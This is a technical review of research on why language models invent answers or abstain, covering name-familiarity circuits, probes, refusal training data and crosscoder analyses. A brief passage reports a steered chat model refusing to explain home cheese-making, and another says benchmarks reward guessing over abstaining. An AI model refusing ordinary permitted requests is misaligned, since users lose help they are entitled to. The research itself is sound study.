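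Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes misfires as cases in which Claude recognizes a name "but doesn't know anything else about that person". This description fits the Karpathy question badly, because Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's choice of paper to its knowledge that he is a deep learning researcher. They also explain the misfire more cautiously, writing that "perhaps" the model activates the "known answer" features because it recognizes his name.

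A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The model may have stored the correct title but been unable to retrieve it before it began to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) offers a way to examine this. It uses the term confabulation only for wrong answers that persist whatever one changes when asking the question, and attributes them to absent or inaccessible memory. If rewording the Karpathy question or sampling more replies often produced a correct title, the invented answer would not count as confabulation.

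The evidence that the name activated the "known answer" features is indirect. Several of these features were active, but they could have responded to Karpathy's fame, the model's information about his work, or both. Asking for a paper by a famous person who has written no research papers, such as LeBron James, would help separate these explanations. If the features were strongly active, they would probably be responding to the name.

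The three groups' weak activity is also a problem for this explanation. In the published percentages, all three were at 16% or less on the unmodified Karpathy question. On the Batkin question, the "known answer" group was at 28%, yet the model apologized. If both sets of percentages use the same scale, this group's activity alone can't explain why the model answered one question and declined the other. Features specific to Karpathy may have contributed, since Jordan's features directly inhibited the "can't answer" group.

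The claim about inhibition has the best support of the five. The attribution graph contains negative connections from the "known answer" features to both other groups, and both groups became more active when the researchers suppressed those features. Stronger suppression produced a larger increase, as the account predicts.

It is less clear whether the model would have abstained without the features, because steering them at −10× does much more than remove a weakly active group. If the model still named the AlexNet paper with the group set to zero, the features' ordinary activity would not have been necessary for the answer.

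Strong negative steering of the same group of features also displaced the correct answer about Jordan. So if the model abstains after such steering, this shows that the features can suppress abstention, but not that suppressing it was a mistake on the Karpathy question.

The claim that misfires explain other invented answers has the least direct evidence. The researchers traced only this one spontaneous error, in a circuit they had found using questions about two athletes. They say "at least some" hallucinations come from misfires, so the share could be anywhere from very small to very large.

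### Partial knowledge as a rival explanation

Alternatively, the model may have known some of Karpathy's work and guessed. The "known answer" features would then have been active for a good reason, since the model had stored at least one of his papers. The error would have come later, when the model chose a famous title from his field over a less famous one he had written. This would be the same type of error as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

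Karpathy's publications make such a mix-up easy. They include "Large-Scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks" and "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". All seven words of the wrong title appear in titles of papers he did write, five of them in the video classification paper. He also taught a Stanford course on convolutional neural networks and measured human accuracy on ImageNet, the image dataset named in the AlexNet title, so texts about him are likely to mention the same subjects as texts about AlexNet.

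In the toy model, partial recall lowers the recognition needed for an answer. If the model half-recalls a paper, $k = 0.5$ and the push to answer is 4.5. It then answers if $r$ is above about 0.39, compared with 0.57 when it recalls nothing. This would help explain why the language model answered despite such weak "known answer" activity.

Turning down the "known answer" group does not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the model will abstain if the group is turned down far enough. Tracing back from the title the model gave would be more useful. If features for Karpathy's real papers were active before the model named the AlexNet paper, it had the relevant information and chose the wrong paper. If only general deep learning features were active, the misfire explanation would be more plausible.

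The remedy also depends on the explanation. If recognition wrongly suppressed the apology, developers should make the model abstain more readily when it can't recall the requested fact. If the model had the right title but chose a more famous one, more abstention would hide an answer it could have given, and better retrieval would help more. Both explanations could be true at once, since a model that is unsure which paper is correct could reasonably either abstain or try again to retrieve the title.

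### Inventions that need no misfire

Some models invent answers even when their internal signals mark a name as unfamiliar. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, the Polish Bielik models produced 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, including 42 who do not exist and 42 real ones about whom the models could recall nothing. An automated review found two refusals and one hedged answer, yet the models' activations separated known from unknown names almost perfectly. Because the models hardly ever abstained, mistaken suppression of abstention isn't needed to explain their invented answers.

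*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide in a panel of models asked about people and projects of differing fame. The models generally abstained more often as recognition fell, but one cluster always wrote a confident biography instead.

In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on a different cue. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, it got about two-thirds wrong and never abstained. Asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than the winner, Rod Steiger. Kazei found no distinct feature for invented answers in this model. They look like its usual attempt to answer, with a fact missing. Answering by default is close to the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues describe in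 Claude, where the default is to abstain.

The type of question matters too. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about invented subjects, with 200 prompts for each of 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the head of a company. Every subject was meant to be unknown, so any definite answer counted as a hallucination. The researchers then compared the rate of invented answers with how predictable each relation is inside the model.

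To measure that, they used real facts to fit a simple formula from the model's vector $s$ for a subject to its vector $o$ for the answer:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ and vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject in a relation. If one formula works well for landmarks and their countries, the model can use the relation's general pattern without much information about a particular landmark. The score is how much closer in direction the predicted vector is to the correct answer than the subject's own vector was, averaged over facts not used in the fitting:

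$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of}\ \left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

Across relations, higher scores correlated with more invented answers in all four models, with coefficients from 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation held after controlling for how much the invented subjects looked like real ones, although a language model other than those tested rated that resemblance. Lu and colleagues stress that their correlational evidence does not show that the formula's fit causes the inventions.

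In the toy model, their result would make the constant 2 in the push to answer depend on the question. If a highly regular relation raised it to 11, the model would invent an answer even for a name it did not recognize at all, since the push to abstain for such a name is 10. Asking the same questions about familiar and unfamiliar names and comparing the invented answers would show how much recognition adds. The Karpathy and Batson questions are one such pair.

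## Does recognising a name predict a correct answer?

One traced error, such as the Karpathy answer, can't show how often a model recognizes a name and still gets a question about it wrong. To find out, researchers have to measure familiarity and accuracy for the same names in the same model. Grzegorz Brzezinka did this at four model sizes in a single-author preprint from July 2026, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*

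### Measuring how concentrated the activations are

Brzezinka tested Polish Bielik chat models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7B model differs from the others because its developers made it by cutting down a larger Bielik model and training the result to imitate the original.

He collected names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group, which makes 504 prompts per model. The invented names are plausible in Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz", and roughly match the famous ones in length. Each prompt asks in Polish who the person is, or what the place is, and requests a one-sentence answer. Unlike in the Gemma experiments, he chose the known names for their fame, so a small model may have few facts about them.

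His starting idea was that recalling a fact should activate a few neurons strongly, whereas making one up should spread the activity over many neurons. He took the activations $a_i$ of the neurons in one MLP layer at the last token of the prompt and turned them into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Two measures then summarise how concentrated the shares are:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

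IPR, the inverse participation ratio, is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity, and 1/IPR is the effective number of active neurons. $S$, the spectral entropy, is high when the activity is spread out. Two invented layers of four neurons show the difference:

| Invented activations | Shares | IPR | Effective number of neurons | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.75, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
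| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 |

A few neurons in language models take very large values on almost any input and would dominate both measures, so Brzezinka first capped each layer's activations at their 99th percentile. He also tried three other settings on the 1.5B model. The signal appeared with all of them, but the published figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the 99th percentile, which gave the best results.

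For comparison, Brzezinka trained a linear probe on the residual stream. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples how to weight the numbers in a vector. The two concentration measures need no training, although he used the labels to pick the best layer and the better measure for each model.

### Familiarity and accuracy at four model sizes

Brzezinka scored each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. He reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so the figures show how well a signal separates the groups but not which group is more concentrated.

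To measure accuracy, he sampled five answers about each athlete and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade them. The strict standard was meant to test only factual correctness, but it also failed some answers for technical reasons, such as being cut off by the length limit. The lenient standard required the right identity and sport and no invented major achievement. An athlete passed only if all five answers passed.

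| Model | Better concentration measure, famous vs invented athletes | Probe, same comparison | Famous athletes passed, strict | Famous athletes passed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes almost perfectly but never gives five fully correct answers about a famous one. Its familiarity signal is therefore a poor predictor of whether its answers are reliable. It is unclear whether familiarity also improves with model size, because famous and invented names are so easy to tell apart that even the 1.5B model has almost no room to improve.

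The small models mostly failed the strict test by adding false details to a correct identification, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A switch that makes the model either answer or abstain is too coarse for this kind of error, because the model can identify Lewandowski correctly and should do so, but without the false title.

Picking the best layer inflates the score, but two checks support the familiarity result. Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the whole selection each time, and only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.72. When he chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, the average score was still 0.93 to 0.97.

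The measures also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, so the odd spelling of invented names can't fully explain the signal. Spelling may still contribute, because the measures separated obscure real names from invented ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.82. A pure familiarity signal should score close to 0.5 on that comparison, since both groups are equally unfamiliar.

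Probes trained on one type of name also worked on other types, averaging 0.92 to 0.99. The weakest results involved cities, whose prompts used a different question. When Brzezinka asked the same question about cities and writers, a probe trained on writers separated the cities almost perfectly, but a probe trained on cities still did worse on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98.

### Right and wrong answers about famous names

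Brzezinka tested whether familiarity predicts accuracy among names a model recognizes, which comparing famous with invented names doesn't show. For each model, he compared those of the 42 famous athletes it described correctly with those it got wrong. He did this under three pass marks, requiring three, four or five correct answers out of five.

The results were inconsistent. In the 1.5B model, which answered wrongly about 23 athletes and correctly about 19, the probe scored 0.584, lower than a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the 11B model it scored 0.929, but that model answered wrongly about only nine athletes. The concentration measures scored 0.681 in the 11B model, slightly below a simpler measure of the model's uncertainty about its first answer token. Brzezinka calls this a mostly negative result. With 42 athletes and a single family of models as judge, he could easily have missed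 a modest signal.

Brzezinka also tested semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much the groups vary. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.776 in the 4.5B model, 0.829 in the 7B model and 0.872 in the 11B model. He concludes that it succeeds at predicting correctness, while the concentration measures fail.

However, these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whereas the test of the concentration measures covered only the famous ones. A signal that recognized famous names perfectly, but carried no information about which answers were right, would do well on the larger set. In the 11B model, 19 athletes had five correct answers. If the model got none of the 84 obscure and invented athletes fully right, the other group consists of those 84 and 23 famous athletes. The signal would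 rank the 19 above all of the 84 and above half of the 23 on average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{84 \times 1 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} \approx 0.89$$

This is higher than the 0.872 for semantic entropy. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the 7B model and 0.84 for the 4.5B model, both also higher than semantic entropy. The published comparison therefore doesn't show that sampling answers detects errors better than recognising names. A detector tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar names can look good at finding false answers when it only finds unfamiliar names.

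### From two extremes to a scale of popularity

In a follow-up preprint, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka replaced the famous and obscure groups with 1,200 real Polish names, grouped into ten bands by Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented names. He tested twelve models, including Bielik, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and PLLuM, a Polish model family whose developers built the larger versions by training Llama and Mistral further on Polish text.

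In the 11B Bielik model, a probe's familiarity score rose with a name's popularity (average rank correlation 0.57), and the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. The probes also separated real from invented names in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, but their scores hardly varied with popularity (correlations of about 0.1). Qwen3-14B answered only 16% of questions correctly even in the most popular band.

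Popularity could explain both trends in Bielik. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict errors after he controlled for page views and type of name, with $p = 0.013$ for Bielik-11B and $p < 0.001$ for Qwen3-14B. Elsewhere in the preprint he calls this question open, so the result is tentative.

The table compares how well the probe separated real from invented names with how well it predicted wrong answers about real names. The last column shows how well semantic entropy predicted those wrong answers.

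| Model | Probe, real vs invented | Probe, wrong vs right answers | Semantic entropy, wrong vs right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.409 | 0.761 |

Familiarity predicts errors across the whole range of popularity in Bielik and PLLuM, though less well than it identifies real names. Qwen3's figure is high, but the model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 names. The figure for Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four that abstains, is misleading because the judge marked about 88% of its abstentions as correct. Gemma abstains mainly on unfamiliar names, so this made it look more accurate on those names. It was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 names it did answer, too few to estimate how well familiarity predicts its errors.

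Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity can make Gemma-4-12B answer without the facts. He subtracted the average vector for unfamiliar athletes from the average for famous ones and added the resulting direction while the model ran. Abstention on obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for all of them. Subtracting the direction instead raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same size produced no abstentions and often garbled the text.

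Brzezinka ended abstention with a push about 13% of the length of the residual stream vector, far smaller than the one in Ferrando and colleagues' abstention tests. However, he applied it at every token, including those of the reply, and Che and Li's results in Gemma 2 suggest that pushing after the name can have a much larger effect than changing the name alone. Brzezinka also derived the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. His experiment shows that a push towards familiarity can produce invented answers, but not that the model's ordinary recognition of a name has the same effect.

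### When recall itself produces the error

A familiar name brings associations with it, and some of them are wrong for the question. Cheang and colleagues measured how many wrong answers arise this way in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name to the tokens after it and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If $P$ is the distribution before the block, $Q$ the one after it and $M$ their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

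$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose a model choosing between two cities gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If blocking the name changes these to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.19. If it changes them only to 70% and 30%, the divergence is less than 0.01, so the answer barely depended on the name.

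Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Errors that depended on the name only slightly less than the average correct answer count as unassociated, so 1,406 may understate how often associations lead to errors.

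Existing detection methods that use internal states or confidence separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, close to chance at the lower end. Training the model to refuse also worked less well on associated errors, with a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 82% on unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they sorted the errors. They selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the name, so blocking that attention was bound to affect them. As a separate check, they corrupted the vectors at the name and at the last token, which affected associated errors about as strongly as correct answers. The name's vector also had nearly the same length in both cases, whereas in unassociated errors it was about 5%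 shorter in the middle layers. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

The usefulness of a familiarity check therefore depends on which names people ask about. Among the least popular subjects, associated errors made up about 1% of all errors, so a check for unfamiliar names could catch nearly all errors. Among the most popular subjects, associated errors made up about 29%, and the check would probably miss many of them.

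A name's associations can affect an answer even when the question isn't about the name. In an informal experiment, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was given a description of a fictional disease outbreak and asked whether the evidence justified public health action. The model was more likely to answer "yes" when the suspected source was named as Mary Mallon, the cook known as "Typhoid Mary", than when the source had a common name or a close misspelling such as "Mallan". The effect was largest when the laboratory result was positive. When the disease was typhoid, the effect was also larger for a cook without symptoms than for one with them, which matches Mallon's history as a carrier who was not ill.

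The experiment used a single famous name and a question deliberately too vague to have a right answer, so it shows that the name influenced the model's answer but not that it caused an error. Still, it suggests a recognised name can change how a model uses the other facts in a prompt.

### A signal of uncertainty after the question

A signal that appears after the whole question, unlike one at the name, could reflect the particular fact the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in two chat models, the first-generation Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They left out questions the models declined and compared the remaining right and wrong answers. They took vectors from the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, between the question and the reply.

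For each sparse autoencoder feature, they compared its average activation on the two groups with a t-statistic. Written so that features that are stronger before errors get a positive score, it is

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{error}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{n_{\text{error}}} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2}{n_{\text{correct}}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers. They again ranked features by their lowest score across entity types. They left out players for Gemma 2B, which declined to answer almost every question about them.

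A high t-statistic doesn't guarantee that a feature can identify individual errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature's activation averages 2.0 on 300 errors and 1.0 on 200 correct answers, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 2. The t-statistic is about 4.9, which is very strong evidence that the averages differ. But if the activations in each group follow a bell curve, the activation is higher on a random error than on a random correct answer only 62% of the time. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested their best feature as a classifier on answers they had not used to select it.

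In Gemma 2B, the best feature reached an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100, meaning its activation was higher on a wrong answer than on a right one about 73% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers it flagged, was 72. This score is hard to interpret alone, because flagging every answer would give the same result if about 56% of answers were wrong.

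On ordinary web text, the feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause investigators have not found. It also raises the scores of words to do with unknown things. Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" feature, but it differs from the unknown-name feature in several ways:

| | Name features | "Unknown" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Models searched | Base Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Chat models Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 9B |
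| Position | Last token of the name | After the whole question |
| Groups compared | Names with at least two facts recalled, and names with none | Wrong answers and right answers |
| Basis of the score | How often the feature is active | How strongly it is active on average |

The AUROC of 73.2 doesn't show that the "unknown" feature distinguishes a question about Michael Jordan's sport from one about the attendance at his fourteenth game, though in principle it could. The wrong answers include those about unfamiliar names, so a feature that only carried forward the signal for an unfamiliar name would also score above chance. Ferrando and colleagues plotted errors on known and unknown names separately, but the AUROC covers both. An AUROC for known names alone would be the fairer test, as it was for the Bielik models.

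Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a statement or answer is true. According to earlier work reviewed in *Not One Belief* (2026), signals of truthfulness concentrate in the answer's tokens and transfer poorly between datasets. Brzezinka's familiarity probes transferred well between types of name, which suggests that familiarity is the more general signal. The same review describes a study in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The calibrated probabilities of the answer's tokens did track correctness.

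A probe that predicts errors may still add little to what a reader can see in the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes of hidden states in the usual test, in which the model writes its own answer. This comparison doesn't apply to the "unknown" feature, which Ferrando and colleagues measured before the answer existed. The paper also reports that automatic rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a false signal. That problem might affect Ferrando and colleagues' results, because they labeled answers by approximate string matching.

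To rule out clues in the answer, the same paper used a puzzle about an ant moving around a grid. The model saw a proposed final position, which gave no hint by itself of whether it was right. A probe detected wrong positions with an AUROC of 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly work out, and 0.58 on paths too long for it to follow. The probe could detect an error only to the extent that the model had worked out the answer. If the same holds for facts about people, a wrong guess at the attendance at Jordan's fourteenth game would be hard to detect, because the model has no stored figure to compare it with.

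## How chat training teaches a model to decline

A model with no stored figure for the attendance at Jordan's fourteenth game should decline to give one, but it has to learn to do so, and it is unlikely to learn this in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text will make some false statements, even if that text is free of errors and includes many admissions of ignorance.

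Their proof connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Mix valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this rule mislabels a share $m$ of the mixture, then the share of false statements among those the model generates is at least

$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

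Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Birthdays are a hard case because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern separates them. With illustrative values of $m = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, at least 18% of the model's statements about birthdays would be false. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of invented answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

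A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements. This doesn't violate the bound, because the model's probabilities would be very different from those of ordinary text, which makes $\delta$ large. To abstain, a model therefore has to depart from the text it learned to imitate, and developers can teach it to do so in chat training.

### Putting refusals into the training data

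In *R-Tuning* (2023), researchers fine-tuned three open base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Their main method teaches a model to give an answer and express its uncertainty in the same reply. A variant, R-Tuning-R, teaches it to reply with phrases such as "I do not know the answer". The variant refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while the pretrained models and models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely refused them. So practice at answering questions did not produce much abstention by itself. However, a model that refused everything would score 100% on unanswerable questions, so this test doesn't show whether the variant still answers the questions it can.

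*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more selective procedure from Meta. It starts from the principle that chat training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, citing earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues. A plausible reason for the principle is that training a model on the correct answer to a question it can't answer rewards it for giving a specific answer when it has nothing to recall. The model may learn that habit along with the fact.

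The procedure has six steps:

1. Researchers take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. They prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
3. They sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Llama 3 grades whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as the reference.
5. Llama 3 also grades how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal for that question.

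Suppose a snippet gives the attendance at Jordan's fourteenth game. The table applies the rule to four invented sets of answers.

| Sampled answers | Correct | Informative | Refusal written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number every time | Yes | Yes | No |
| A different wrong number every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right number in some answers only | Mixed | Yes | No |
| "The game drew a crowd" every time | Not clearly | No | No |

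Meta's researchers use the resulting examples to encourage the model to answer only what it knows and to refuse when it is unsure. But the refusals are for questions it gets "consistently" wrong, which leaves out some questions it is unsure about. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent samples, all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The researchers do not give the number of samples. With five, a question the model gets right 10% of the time would receive a refusal 59% of the time, but one it gets right 30% of the time would receive a refusal only 17% of the time, even though most of its answers are wrong. The refusals therefore mostly cover questions the model clearly can't answer, and it gets less practice at declining when it partly knows the answer. The Karpathy question may be such a case.

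The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind gives much less detail in *Gemma 2* (2024). The team reports using refusal data alongside examples of hedging and of better attribution to the text in the prompt, and says that factuality improved without lowering other scores. It does not say how much of this data it used or how it chose which questions to refuse.

The Gemma Team does report that a larger "teacher" model wrote most of the replies Gemma 2 learned to imitate, and this may matter more. The teacher probably has more facts stored than the 2B model, so it will answer some questions that the small model can't, and the small model then trains on answers it has no facts to support. The teacher's refusals would reflect gaps in its own knowledge, which may be a poor guide to the gaps in the 2B model's. This is close to what Meta's principle is meant to prevent, and it could help explain why Gemma 2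 2B declines only about a third of questions about unknown names while Llama 3.1 8B declines most of them. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the two models also differ in size. The Gemma Team also used other training stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores the replies and training favors the high-scoring ones.

### Why training might settle on the name

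The Llama procedure attaches refusals to questions, so its examples could in principle teach the model to check whether it knows the particular fact. But a model can make the right choice on most questions by checking only whether the name is familiar. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions concern familiar names, and the model lacks the fact for 60 of them. The other 600 concern unfamiliar names, and the model lacks the fact for 540. A model that answers every question about a familiar name and declines the rest would make the right choice on 880 of the 1,000.

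| Rule the model could learn | Right decisions | Invented answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Refuse if the name is unfamiliar | 880 | 60 | 60 |
| Refuse if the fact is missing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the base model already has a familiarity signal, training can get 880 decisions right by linking that signal to a refusal. Getting the other 120 right requires a signal for the requested fact, which may be much harder to build. The 60 invented answers that remain are misfires, which persist after training because the name was the easiest usable cue.

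The calculation shows only that a model could use the shortcut. Refusal training by Cheang and colleagues worked less well on errors that came from associations with the name, which is consistent with models using the shortcut.

Later models still have this problem. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite several methods that train abstention through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but the ten chat models they examined still leaned towards an answer on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Most of these questions test something other than familiarity with a name, such as whether a passage contains the answer.

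Evaluations, by contrast, often encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong, but it still got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors. Developers who select models by accuracy can therefore undo some of what refusal examples teach. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself. For example, a model told that abstaining earns 75% credit should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

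### Looking for features that chat training adds

Refusal examples may teach the network to connect an existing familiarity signal to a new output, or they may build new features that detect missing information. Ferrando and colleagues favor the first account because a feature they found in the base model also affected abstention in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that also suggests reuse, in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts and strengthens existing components and changes the upper layers more than the lower ones. Minder and colleagues add that conclusive evidence for this view is still missing.

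They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B directly, using a crosscoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the vectors of both models at the same token and layer, here layer 13 of 26. It computes one shared strength $f_j$ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

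If a feature matters only in the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink towards zero length. A score compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, and a base direction of zero length gives 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if the score is above 0.9.

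The earlier version of the method exaggerated the number of such features. In training, it penalized each feature by the feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths. If both models contain the same signal, with strength 1 and length 1, one shared feature has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. A chat-only copy and a base-only copy have a combined penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ and rebuild the vectors equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. The penalty can also shrink a weak but real base direction to zero.

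Minder and colleagues checked for both faults by testing how well each supposedly chat-only direction explains the base model's vectors. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the older crosscoder failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features, so that splitting a signal in two uses two of the limited places. Most of its chat-only features passed.

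Among the features that passed is one they label "knowledge boundaries". Its peak activation on four questions was:

| Question | Activation |
|---|---|
| What is the current Gold price? | 52.4 |
| What determines the current Gold price? | 0 |
| How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday? | 46.4 |
| Who are the Giants? | 0 |

The feature separates two questions about the same team, which a familiarity signal at the name cannot do. But words like "current" and "yesterday" may be enough to trigger it, so it may not depend on what the model can recall. A second chat-only feature is active when a request leaves out information the model needs. Minder and colleagues don't show either feature responding to unfamiliar names. Their results are therefore evidence that chat training adds or strengthens signals for missing information, but not evidence that it does so for missing facts about a person.

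Even these two features may partly reuse signals from the base model. For both, the base direction is about a tenth as long as the chat direction, so the crosscoder represents them as nearly absent from the base model. The check for split signals gave less extreme results. It fits the chat direction to the crosscoder's copies of the base and chat vectors and compares the best-fitting sizes. A ratio of 0 means the signal is absent from the base copy, and 1 means it is equally present. The ratio was 0.25 for "knowledge boundaries" and 0.38 for missing user information. Both are under the cutoff of 0.5 but above zero, so some related signal may already exist in the base model, although Minder and colleagues point out that even a wholly new feature can score above zero if it correlates with others.

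They also steered the chat model with two chat-only features linked to safety refusal. When they turned up the one for harmful requests, the model said it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home, then explained the process in general terms. Chat-only features can change how a reply opens, but this experiment doesn't show whether they affect abstention.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Every conversation contains these markers, so they are a natural place for a default to start. This would fit with Claude guessing pickleball in plain text but apologizing in a chat.

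Minder and colleagues measured the markers' importance by running the chat model's later layers on vectors from the base model. Using the chat model's own vectors at the markers alone brought the output at least as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features they tested. Adding that half cut the difference in predictions over the early part of the reply by 50%, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. The tests used ordinary chat requests, so a default to abstain may account for little of the difference.

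The same technique could test the reuse account. Researchers could pass the base model's vector at an unfamiliar name to the chat model's later layers and leave everything else unchanged. If the chat model still declined, the signal at the name would predate chat training.

### Following the circuit through training

None of these researchers tracked how a default of abstaining forms during training. Ferrando and colleagues and Minder and colleagues compared models before and after chat training, and Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active on different text. The training procedures for Gemma and Llama can suggest how Claude acquired its "can't answer" features, but they are not evidence about Claude.

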